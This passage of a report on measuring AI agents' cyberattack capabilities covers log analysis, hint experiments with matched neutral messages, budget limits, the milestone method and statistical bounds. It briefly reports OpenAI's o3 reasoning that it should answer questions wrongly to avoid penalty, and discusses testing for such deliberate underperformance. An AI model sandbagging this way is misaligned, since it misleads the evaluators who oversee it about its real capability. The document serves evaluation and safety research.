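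Logs can also expose faults in the test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collect cases in which tool errors accounted for more than half of an agent's failed tasks, and one in which a scoring bug made a model's result 16% too low. They also quote OpenAI's o3 reasoning that it should answer physics questions wrongly because it would be penalised for doing too well. Such an admission is strong evidence of deliberate underperformance, but its absence does little to rule that out, since a model may not write its reasons down.

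Most other causes are hard to establish by reading logs. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) had five language models read the full log of each run and choose the main obstacle from seven categories, such as poor planning, badly executed commands or failure to adapt. At least four of the five agreed on only 12 of 23 runs from the four main models. In every setting, most of the judgments also said the surrounding software contributed, for example when a checker accepted a step as complete although it hadn't worked. In one of the two attack scenarios, no agent that followed the expert's list of ten subtasks reached the last three, so the logs held no evidence about those subtasks. Lohrasbi and colleagues treat the judges' explanations as interpretations and don't claim to have established causes, which would take an experiment.

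### Failures before exposure

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on a task about reusing information. The agent has to find a randomly generated value, complete 2, 8 or 20 intermediate actions, and then use the value to get the final result. The agent passes the third of ten checkpoints, exposure, when the exact value appears in its log.

Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the task in 5 of 15 runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro completed it in all 15. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never saw the value it needed to reuse. It saw the value in the other 6 runs and succeeded in 5 of them, so trouble holding on to information could explain at most one failure.

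As a first remedy, the researchers planned to remind the agent of the value shortly before it was needed and compare this with a neutral message. Both runs got far enough to receive their message in only 2 of 5 pairs. All four of those runs succeeded whichever message they got, so the agent didn't need the reminder.

Another possible explanation came from the logs. In failed runs, Flash kept trying to log in to a remote-access service when it should have been looking through the web services, which were the valuable targets. This was only a hypothesis, because a confused agent might try useless logins for many reasons.

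### A hint and a neutral message

To test the hypothesis, Shao and colleagues wrote a hint that told the agent which services were web services and which was for remote access. The hint didn't reveal the value, its location or any later step. They also wrote a neutral message with the same number of bytes and lines, since any interruption might change an agent's behaviour. For each generated version of the task, one run received the hint, one received the neutral message and one received nothing. The messages arrived after the agent completed its second command, regardless of how well the run was going.

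After a small pilot, the researchers finalized the messages, run order and analysis, then tested Flash on 92 new versions of the task, each with eight intermediate actions. Software faults ended five of the neutral-message runs, leaving 87 complete pairs. Flash saw the value in 83 of the 87 runs with the hint (95.4%) and 57 of the 87 with the neutral message (65.5%).

In 55 pairs, both runs had the same result, so those pairs can't show whether the hint mattered. In the other 32, the run with the hint did better 29 times and the run with the neutral message did better 3 times. If the hint had no effect, each of these 32 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 390,000 attempts. This calculation is McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results.

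Once Flash had seen the value, it nearly always finished. Across all three conditions, 205 of 210 exposed runs succeeded (97.6%).

On its own, that figure is open to the objection that applied to RangeBench, that runs that survive a hard early step may be unusually strong. If only strong runs found the value unaided, the extra runs that got past that step with the hint should have failed more often afterwards. But 86 of 88 exposed runs succeeded with the hint, and 56 of 57 succeeded with the neutral message. Flash could evidently reuse information over eight intermediate actions even without the hint.

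The size of the hint's effect is less certain than its direction. The hint added 30 percentage points compared with the neutral message, but only 23 compared with no message, because runs with no message reached exposure more often (about 72% of the time) than runs with the neutral message. The neutral message may have distracted the agent a little, or the difference between those two groups may be due to chance.

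### The same hint on a newer model

Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same task versions, messages and limits, and this time the hint did harm.

| Model and message | Runs | Saw the value | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hint | 87 | 83 (95.4%) | 82 (94.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, neutral message | 87 | 57 (65.5%) | 56 (64.4%) |
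| Gemini 3.7 Flash, hint | 91 | 72 (79.1%) | 28 (30.8%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, neutral message | 91 | 90 (98.9%) | 40 (44.0%) |

For the newer model, 20 pairs differed in exposure, and 19 of them favoured the neutral message. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 25,000 attempts. The hint's effect on completing the task was less clear (P = 0.08).

The newer model also stalled at a later step than the older one. Of the 249 Gemini 3.7 Flash runs that saw the value, only 90 (36.1%) finished. With the neutral message, the older model found the value in 66% of runs and finished 98% of those. The newer model found it in 99% of runs but finished only 44% of those.

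No Rasch scale can represent that reversal. It is a clear example of crossing curves, which Mokken's stricter assumptions also rule out. If only completed runs are counted, the newer model looks weaker at the whole task, although it is much better at the first part.

Without the neutral message as a comparison, an evaluator would have concluded that the hint helped the newer model finish. Subtracting the runs in the table from the published totals leaves about 87 exposed Gemini 3.7 Flash runs that received no message, and about 22 of those (roughly 25%) finished. The rate was 39% for exposed runs with the hint and 44% for those with the neutral message. It seems more likely that any interruption helped, though the researchers didn't set out to test this.

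A diagnosis of a stall applies only to one model on one task with one set of supporting software. A hint that helped one model can lower the next model's score, so evaluators who reuse it without checking may underestimate what the new model can do, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The old hint is still worth including in one comparison, because a change in its effect shows that the stall has moved. The evaluators then need a new hypothesis for the new stall.

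Shao and colleagues don't explain why the hint backfired or what stopped Gemini 3.7 Flash later on. The limits they held constant may have contributed. For example, they capped each response at 1,024 tokens, which may have suited the older model better. If so, the set-up would partly explain the later stall.

Their other three tasks show how a comparison can fail to test what its designers intended:

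- In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 4 of 5 short runs and 2 of 5 long ones, as if it forgot a secret over time. But all five long runs found the secret. Three then failed at an extra search that only the long version required, and the other two used the secret correctly.
- In another, about recovering from a failed strategy, both Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in all 30 runs, so there was no stall to study.
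- The last was meant to compare how agents respond when an unclear result recurs. None of the 20 runs in that comparison went back to the original strategy and saw a second unclear result.

### Hints on larger targets

AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, provides evidence on how missing information affects agents attacking more realistic targets. Besides its internal networks, it has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. At the lowest of three hint levels, the agent gets only the application's address. The next level adds the vulnerable pages, and the highest adds the type of vulnerability on each page.

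GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the vulnerabilities when given only the address and 33.0% at the highest hint level, a gain of 0.95 logits, compared with 0.62 on the internal networks. Most agents gained more from learning which pages were vulnerable than from learning the type of vulnerability. One agent improved by 21.8 percentage points from the first hint.

This resembles the exposure problem in Shao and colleagues' task, since an agent can't attack a page it hasn't found. The detection rates fit that explanation. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Deeper vulnerabilities might also be harder to exploit, but the gain from naming the pages suggests that much of the difference comes from failing to find them.

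On the internal networks, giving agents a map helped several of them only slightly, and naming specific weaknesses helped more. Knowing where the machines are evidently isn't enough if the agent still has to work out which ones are worth attacking. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness.

These hints are less precise than the one in Shao and colleagues' experiment because each level adds several facts at once, and there is no neutral message of the same length for comparison. They show that a lack of information was an important limit overall, but not which missing fact stopped a particular run.

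Evaluators also need to rule out luck as an explanation for a stall. GPT-5.5 reached 31.7% of the internal targets in an average run, but 43.9% in at least one of three runs, so a typical run missed more than a quarter of the targets the model had shown it could reach. On one network, it failed to break into a service with a ready-made tool in one run and succeeded in another by writing its own attack. Anyone who read only the log of the failed run might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

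Other stalls didn't depend on luck. On one chain, agents took over a company's internal wiki but never searched it thoroughly enough to find the login details they needed next. No agent in the main evaluation completed that chain, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for hacking tests. Something odd about this step may block every agent, or the agents may share a general weakness at gathering information. Testing them on a second network with the same kind of step in a different setting could help show which explanation is right.

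### Running out of budget and stopping early

Liu and colleagues allowed 150 steps for each web application and 500 for each internal network, with a two-hour limit on both. On the internal networks, GLM-5.1 runs lasted 111 minutes on average and Kimi 2.6 runs 104, so many of them must have ended at or near the limit. GPT-5.5 runs averaged 85 minutes, so some of its lead may come from working faster. We can't tell how much from the published scores, but rerunning the slower models with a four-hour limit could help measure it.

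Twelve of Claude Opus 4.7's runs on the networks ended in refusals, and Liu and colleagues left these runs out of its score. Excluding them is better than counting them as failures, but it makes the comparison less fair if the model refused more often on some networks than on others.

When a run ends at its token limit, plotting milestones reached against tokens used can show whether the budget held the model back. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, older models' curves flattened early, while newer models kept improving as the limit rose. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so evaluators should check whether the curve stays flat over at least one doubling, not just over the last million tokens. Even if it does, the model could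 still succeed with more tokens.

Many failed runs end well before their budget limit. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the agents usually stopped because they considered the work complete. It also notes that such runs can't show whether a larger budget would help, because the agents seldom used up the one they had.

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, measured what happens when agents continue after they would have stopped. They tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on ExploitBench, with up to 2,000 turns per run. Without prompts to continue, DeepSeek stopped voluntarily in 96.7% of its runs and MiMo in 92.7%. With an automatic prompt to continue after each stop, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 to 4.90 of the 16 flags, and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39.

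Those averages compare separate sets of runs, but the same effect appears within single runs. After their first stop, 46% of DeepSeek's continued runs and 54% of MiMo's earned at least one more flag, so roughly half of the first stops were premature. The other continued runs earned no more flags, which makes it more likely that the model had reached a real limit.

Gains also became rare as the runs went on. DeepSeek earned an average of 1.57 flags between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, about 42% of its turns were further attempts to stop. It also gained less on the harder bugs, with 2.44 flags on the 21 bugs that Mythos Preview had fully exploited and 1.20 on the other 20. So continuing a run can correct for an agent that gives up too soon, but not every model will then reach the top of the scale.

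An agent's judgment that a capability is out of reach is poor evidence of a limit. After DeepSeek's notes described an unachieved capability as impossible, it still achieved that capability later in the run in 10.6% of cases. For MiMo, the figure was 13.7%, and the two models together had 61 such successes. They achieved the same capabilities about twice as often in runs without such a judgment, but the comparison is uneven because it counts successes from the whole of those runs and only successes after the judgment in the others. Runs with little chance of success may also lead to both the judgment and the failure.

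Kang and colleagues also changed how the software preserved the agents' notes over long runs, and scores rose further. On the 21 easier bugs, MiMo earned 67.0% of the available flags across three runs, compared with 32.4% when it could stop at any point. GPT-5.5 had earned 58.6% on the same bugs, but with only 300 turns per run. The ranking of the two models therefore depends partly on how long the evaluators made each one run. Simply keeping DeepSeek going on these bugs raised its cost per run from $0.21 to $3.36, for an average gain of 2.4 flags.

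### A diagnostic procedure

Suppose that a model gets into the invented clinic's network but rarely gains control of it. The evaluators can look for the cause in five steps:

1. Locate the stall. Run the scenario about ten times and note the first milestone that each run misses. Check the logs at that point for refusals, tool errors and unused budget. If the runs stall in many different places, variation between attempts is a better explanation than any single step. If eight of ten stall at Control, that step deserves a closer look.
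2. Use a prepared start. Begin some runs just before Control, with the access and information that a successful earlier run would have provided. Success here points to the earlier part of the run, where the agent may have missed something or used up its budget. Failure points to Control itself. A second set of runs that begin just after Control shows whether the agent could do the shutdown.
3. Add one hint, with a control. Write a hint that removes one suspected obstacle and a neutral message of the same length, and fix both before the runs begin. Use each version of the scenario once with each message. Ten pairs will often be too few. If the hint wins in all five pairs that differ, the P-value is still 0.06, and it takes six out of six to reach 0.03. In the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 37% of pairs differed, so ten pairs would have produced only about four.
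4. Extend the budget. Remove the hint, let the agent continue past its own stopping point, and raise the limit several times over. Record how many tokens it has used at each new milestone. If it now gains control, the original stall came from the budget or from stopping early, and the log of the first run shows which.
5. Swap the step for an equivalent one. Replace the weakness that leads to Control with another that other models find about equally hard, and leave the rest of the network alone. A model that passes the new version has a narrow problem with the old one. If most models do better on the new version, the old step is odd and should not anchor a difficulty scale. A model that fails both probably has a broader weakness.

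A model that still fails after all this probably lacks the ability, at least with the software and tools it had. Deliberate underperformance remains possible, because a model can ignore a hint or waste a larger budget on purpose. To test for this, evaluators can repeat the run from the prepared start, varying what they tell the model a high score would lead to. If success changes with the statement, the model's choices are affecting the score. An unchanged result doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance, because the model may have recognised every version as a test.

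## Estimating the chance of completing the whole chain

Knowing the step where a model stalls isn't enough to estimate its chance of completing the whole attack, and full runs may not be enough either. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, an evaluator who makes 100 full runs will see no successes about 90% of the time. Seeing none would be even more likely if the chance were 1 in 10,000, so the evaluator couldn't tell the two apart.

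### Multiplying the milestones

Phuong and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024 with the milestone method. They measure how often the agent succeeds from a prepared start at each milestone, and the product of these rates is the estimated chance of completing the task:

P(whole chain) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching milestone 2 for an agent that has already reached milestone 1.

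Suppose an agent makes 20 runs from each of four starting points and succeeds 10, 5, 4 and 8 times. Its success rates are 50%, 25%, 20% and 40%, and their product, the estimated chance of completing the whole chain, is 1%. These 80 attempts at single milestones are equivalent to only about 48 full runs, because a full run makes an average of 1.65 attempts before it fails or finishes. If the true chance is 1%, 48 full runs will contain no successes 62% of the time. The estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points with full runs and 0.75 with the milestone method. The milestone estimate varies less because it uses 20 attempts at the last milestone, whereas 48 full runs would reach it about once.

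Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, give a general proof that N samples at each milestone produce an estimate at least as steady as N full runs. They use an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the exact one leads to the same conclusion. If pᵢ is the success rate at milestone i and p is the product of all the rates, the exact variance is

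(p₁² + p₁(1 − p₁)/N) × … × (pₖ² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N) − p²

This variance equals p(1 − p) when N is 1 and approaches zero as N grows. Plotted against 1/N, it is a straight line or curves upward, so it never exceeds p(1 − p)/N, the variance for N full runs.

The multiplication doesn't require the milestones to be independent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which multiplies success rates across the phases of a cyberattack in a risk model, notes that this is the chain rule of probability, as long as each rate is conditional on success in all the earlier phases. The milestone method also assumes that every successful run passes through the listed milestones, and that a prepared state is as good a starting point as the states the agent would reach on its own.

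### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues compared the method with full runs on ten tasks, using GPT-4o for six of them and GPT-3.5 for the other four. The tasks included debugging a program and following a trail of puzzles through folders. For each task, they did 100 full runs and took 100 samples per milestone. For the later milestones, they started each sample from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone.

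They graded the full runs under two rules. The strict rule required a correct answer at every milestone, in order, and the other required only a correct final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit (97.5%) | Success under the strict rule | Success by final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
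| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |
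| Average | | 44.4% | | 46.1% | 58.2% |

Under the strict rule, only the agent-script task fell outside its interval. When only the final answer counted, seven tasks did, all with success rates above the upper limit. Marathon pace and Collatz sequence were within two percentage points of the limit, which is less than the sampling error of 100 full runs. For scavenger hunt and freon volume, the upper limit was about 30 points below the true rate, a gap that chance can't explain.

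Both rules graded the same runs, so the difference between them comes entirely from runs that got the right final answer without the prescribed intermediate answers. On the freon task, 33 of the 100 runs did this. Højmark and colleagues explain that a fixed list of milestones covers only some of the ways to succeed. They deliberately chose tasks whose steps depend on each other, which favours the method, so they expect a larger bias on more open-ended tasks.

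Results from computer security support that expectation. In *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find a flaw in real software, write an input that triggers it, and repair it. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.9% of the 920 tasks but repaired the flaw the designers intended on only 22.2%. An estimate that counted only repairs of the intended flaw would have missed two thirds of the successes. In a dangerous capability evaluation, this error makes a model look safer than it is.

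The milestone method also gives an estimate of zero if there is any milestone the agent never passes. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues had an expert choose among several actions that the model proposed, ranked by how likely the model was to take them. Choosing the i-th action multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), so choosing even the first-ranked action halves the estimate, however easy the step. On the double-then-double task, which the agent completed 96% of the time, Højmark and colleagues got an estimate of 0.4% from this expert-based method, about what eight first-ranked choices would give.

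### Prepared states and the agent's own states

The only miss under the strict rule, on the agent-script task, had a different cause. Only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. All 100 samples of the second milestone started from those seven solutions, so the interval, which treats the samples as independent, was too narrow. Starting from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate from 0.1% to 4.3%. The measured rate was 1%, a rough figure because it comes from one success in 100 runs.

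A clean prepared state can make an agent look more capable than it is because it contains none of the agent's own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model becomes more likely to make errors after seeing its earlier ones. Performance on a simple repetitive task improved when the researchers showed the model less of its history. This may matter less for models that reason before they answer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the same research, notes that such reasoning removed the effect on the simple lookups and sums the researchers used.

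A prepared state can also make an agent look less capable if it leaves out something useful. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four DeepSeek models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. The models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the prompt didn't mention the first, and 57.2% when it included an answer to the first, though the instructions also differed between the two prompts. The way evaluators describe earlier progress may therefore change a success rate by 20 points, even if the information is irrelevant to the task.

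Shi and colleagues' data allow a test of the method on a security task. In a separate set of runs, they gave agents a triggering input and the resulting crash report and asked only for the repair. Multiplying the rate of finding a flaw by the repair rate in these runs gives a milestone estimate, which can be compared with the results of the full runs.

| Model | Found and triggered a flaw | Repaired it from a prepared start | Product | Full runs that did both |
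|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% | 77.4% | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.9% | 82.3% | 20.5% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6% | 77.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 30.2% | 58.5% | 17.7% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 84.1% | 33.4% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 83.0% | 39.3% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 87.1% | 59.1% | 65.9% |

The first four models attempted 615 tasks and the last three attempted 920. The product is too high for three of the older models and too low for the other four models. An agent that finds a flaw itself has already used part of its $10 and 90 minutes, which probably makes the repair harder. But it also knows the flaw well, and the flaws it finds are likely to be easier than average, much as the runs that survive a hard first step are stronger than average. These advantages seem to outweigh the smaller remaining budget for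 the three newest models, which repaired 92% to 97% of the flaws they found.

### Retries and saved progress

An attacker can also try again after a failure, and the value of retrying depends on how much progress the failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse a chain of k milestones in which the attacker can make up to B attempts. Each attempt is at one milestone and, in the simplest case, has the same small chance p of success.

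If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. That streak can begin at any of B − k + 1 points, each with a pᵏ chance of success. Adding these chances gives an upper bound of (B − k + 1)pᵏ, or about Bpᵏ when B is large and success is rare.

Now suppose the agent keeps every milestone it has reached, so it needs only k successes anywhere among its B attempts. There are B!/(k!(B − k)!) ways to choose which attempts succeed, or roughly Bᵏ/k! when B is much larger than k. For each choice, the chance that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ, so the chance of completing the chain is approximately (Bp)ᵏ/k!.

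With four milestones, a 0.1% success rate at each and 100 attempts, the chance of finishing is about 1 in 10 billion if failures erase everything and 1 in 240,000 if the agent keeps its progress. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first chance but multiplies the second by 16. Many real attacks would fall between these extremes. A stolen password may still work after a failed attempt, while a dropped connection may force the agent to repeat several steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cover such cases by dividing the chain into segments, so a failure erases only progress within the current segment.

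Saved progress is less valuable if it contains mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse a process that checks each intermediate result and keeps the first one that passes. Allowing more retries makes the process less likely to run out of attempts, but it doesn't make the accepted results more accurate. If 1% of accepted results are wrong, the process can guarantee at most a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance that 100 steps are all correct, however many retries it allows. This is a worst case, because an agent may notice and repair an earlier mistake.

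Starting over can therefore be better than continuing. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resumed coding agents from points within failed runs. In all 47 failed runs of their main agent, they found a point after which the chance of success was below 15%, with 95% confidence. They calculated that abandoning runs at the best measured point and starting over would raise expected success from 44% to 57%, and they confirmed an advantage with real restarts.

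### What forty failures can support

The same formulas help interpret a test with no successes. Phuong and colleagues ran Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a four-milestone task, "Implement paper", starting each model ten times from a prepared state at every milestone. Both models failed every time. The researchers reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance that one full run succeeds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a clean sheet, and ask how many attempts a model could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%.

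The first step is to find which success rates the record rules out. If the rate is p at every milestone, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which equals 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so p is at most 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. The rates could be unequal, but among sets of rates that give the same chance of 40 failures, equal rates have the largest product.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 0.0881⁴, which stays below 1% for B up to 169 attempts. This bound ignores the attempts used up by passes that fail partway. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for them raises the limit to 185 attempts, and at 186 the chance can exceed 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10 attempts, because the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

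Other clean sheets give these limits for the same risk and confidence:

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts allowed if failures erase everything | Attempts allowed if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the number of tests from 10 to 20 per milestone raises the first limit about 14-fold but doesn't quite double the second. Certifying a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone chain would take about 1,200 failures if the agent always has to start over and 16 million if it keeps its progress. Evaluators can't realistically collect 16 million failures. The limits also grow quickly with the number of milestones, which could tempt designers to split one obstacle into several.

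The limits hold only under these assumptions:

- The agent has to reach every milestone in order and has no other route.
- Each attempt uses up one unit of the budget, and a failure erases exactly the progress that the reset rule specifies.
- The evaluators fix the number of tests in advance. Each test of a milestone has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others.
- In a real campaign of attempts, the chance of success at a milestone never exceeds the rate from the prepared state, whatever has happened before.

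The test can't check the last assumption, and learning between attempts could violate it. Shi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a summary of each failed run and advice on what had gone wrong, then let it start again. Its overall success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. They attribute the gain to the feedback because, without guidance, agents usually failed again on tasks they had failed once. An agent that kept good notes might give itself similar feedback. The limits of 169 and 10 are therefore more useful for showing how much saved progress matters than as guarantees about a real attacker.

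### A shared cause of success

Even without learning, the assumption can fail if every milestone depends on the same plan. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of starting with the right plan, and passes every milestone with that plan but none without it. In runs from a prepared state, the agent makes a new plan each time, so it succeeds 5% of the time and the product for four milestones is about 6 in a million. In a full run, the agent uses one plan for all four milestones, so its real chance of finishing is 5%.

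Forty tests of this agent would produce no successes 13% of the time. The evaluators would then report a risk of at most 1%, although the agent has a 5% chance of finishing within four attempts. Retrying with the same plan would not help it, so its chance is still 5% after 169 attempts. Multiplication can therefore greatly underestimate the chance of finishing in a single run, and the formula for saved progress can greatly overestimate it over a long series of retries. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-milestone version of this example to show why a limit on average success rates isn't enough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that its risk model neglects correlation between stages.

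Real agents show a similar dependence between runs. Shen and colleagues ran their coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and it succeeded in 68% of all runs. If every run had an independent 68% chance of success, the agent would pass about seven tasks all eight times and would almost never fail a task all eight times. It actually passed 77 tasks every time and failed 28 every time, because some tasks were within its ability and others were not.

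Milletarì and Kundu (2026) handle this in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* by treating runs as independent only once the task's own success probability is fixed. In one of their examples, an agent has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, for an average of 35%. Its chance of succeeding twice in a row on a randomly chosen task is 19%, which comes from squaring each rate before averaging. Squaring the 35% average instead gives 12%, which is too low.

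An ability model applies the same idea to milestones. The analyst multiplies the chances at one level of ability and then averages the products over all plausible levels:

P(whole chain) = average of [σ(θ + u − b₁) × … × σ(θ + u − bₖ)]

As before, θ is the model's usual ability and u is the run's deviation from it. The b values are the step difficulties of the sequential model. In the earlier example of good and bad plans, half the runs have an 80% chance at every step and the other half have a 20% chance. Multiplying the 50% success rates from three prepared starts gives 12.5%. The ability model gives the correct answer of 26%, which is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³.

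Estimating how much runs vary takes several milestones per run, so it makes sense to let some prepared-start runs continue toward the end of the chain, even though the basic milestone method doesn't require this.

Uncertainty about a model's ability can also raise its estimated chance of completing the whole chain. Suppose four steps each have a difficulty of 0 and the best estimate of the model's ability is −3. At that ability, its chance of completing all four is about 5 in a million. But if −4, −3 and −2 are equally plausible abilities, the average chance is 69 in a million, or 14 times as high, mostly because the model might be better than the best estimate.

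If the model under test has never passed a milestone but stronger models have, the analyst can use their results to estimate the milestone's difficulty and avoid an estimate of zero for the whole chain. A model with an ability of −1 attempting a milestone with a difficulty of 1, for example, has a 12% chance at each attempt and would fail ten times in a row 28% of the time. If no model has ever passed the milestone, the estimate depends mainly on the analyst's prior.

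Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate the chance of at least one success in many independent attempts by fitting a beta distribution to the success rates of different problems and averaging over it. If every scenario has a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts at one of them will succeed at least once 63% of the time. If the rates instead follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, which has the same mean but puts most scenarios near zero, the average chance is 22%. They checked their predictions against 10,000 real attempts per problem and found them more accurate than those of earlier methods. Their method assumes that each attempt starts afresh, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns from its failures.

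An ability model can't account for a route that is missing from the list of milestones. Evaluators can look for signs of one by grading some full runs only on the final outcome. If the model predicts a 1% chance of success and 3 of 50 full runs succeed, a result at least that high would occur only 1.4% of the time if the prediction were correct. The cause could be an unlisted route or a prepared state that was harder than the ones the agent reaches by itself. Evaluators can start by checking the logs of the three successful runs.

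## Putting different attack scenarios on one scale

A model that averages 12 of 20 steps in scenario A may be much less capable than one that averages 12 of 20 in scenario B. Suppose both scenarios give the model a prepared start at every step. If every step in A has a difficulty of 0 logits, an average of 12 requires an ability of about 0.4. If every step in B has a difficulty of 2, the same average requires an ability of about 2.4. The model tested in B would then average about 18 steps in A, while the model tested in A would average about 3 in B.

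In gated chains, even two scenarios with the same steps can give different counts if the order differs. If one of 20 steps is impossible and the rest are trivial, every model scores 12 when the impossible step comes thirteenth and 2 when it comes third.

Fitting a separate Rasch model to each scenario doesn't make the results comparable, because each model's scale has an arbitrary zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in one model leaves its predictions unchanged. An ability of 1 in one scenario therefore can't be compared with an ability of 1 in another until something links the two scales.

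### Equating and weaker links

Linking is any translation of results from one test to another, and equating is its strongest form. Moses (2025) writes in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that equated scores can be used interchangeably for any purpose, as if they came from the same test. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reserve the term "equating" for versions of a single test with the same specification, conditions and purpose, and about the same difficulty and reliability.

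Moses lists six conditions for equating. Attack scenarios meet some of them more easily than others:

| Condition | What it requires | How two attack scenarios fare |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same ability | Doubtful if one is an office network and the other controls industrial equipment |
| Same conditions | Instructions, time limits and scoring match | Achievable, since evaluators choose the budget, tools and hints |
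| Equal and high reliability | Both scores are precise, and equally so | Unlikely if one chain has 4 milestones and the other 32 |
| Equity | At any given ability, it doesn't matter which test a model takes | Fails if one score is noisier than the other |
| Population invariance | The translation is the same whichever group of models produced it | Uncertain, but evaluators can check it by developer |
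| Symmetry | Translating a score to the other test and back returns the original | Easy, since it depends only on the formula |

Moses describes these conditions as ideals that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary from the Rasch tradition, calls one of them, equal reliability, "more of a convenience than a requirement".

Unequal reliability can make an alarm more likely in one attack scenario than in another, even when a model's expected percentage of milestones passed is the same in both. Suppose evaluators raise an alarm when a model passes at least half the milestones, with one attempt at each from a prepared start. A model with a 40% chance of passing each milestone would set off the alarm 52% of the time in a scenario with 4 milestones, but only 16% of the time in one with 32. A developer who wanted to avoid the alarm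 would therefore prefer the longer scenario.

The best candidates for equating are networks that one program builds to the same specification, such as the three-machine chains in RangeBench. Separately designed ranges, such as The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, can support only a weaker link between their scores.

One weaker link is a concordance, a table that pairs scores on two different tests. American universities have long used one for the SAT and ACT admissions tests. Moses notes that the pairing differs between men and women, largely because mathematics made up 50% of the SAT score in the comparison and 25% of the ACT score. A concordance between a scenario that is mostly web attacks and one that is mostly moving between machines could similarly differ between developers, because a developer's models may be much better at one than the other.

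*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) introduced measures of how much a link depends on the group, based on the root-mean-square difference between each group's translation and the overall one. Suppose the shift between two scenarios is 0.8 logits overall, but 0.4 for half the models and 1.2 for the other half. The root-mean-square difference is 0.4 logits, or 0.4 standard deviations if the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The two groups' shifts differ by 0.8 logits, which is as large as the overall shift.

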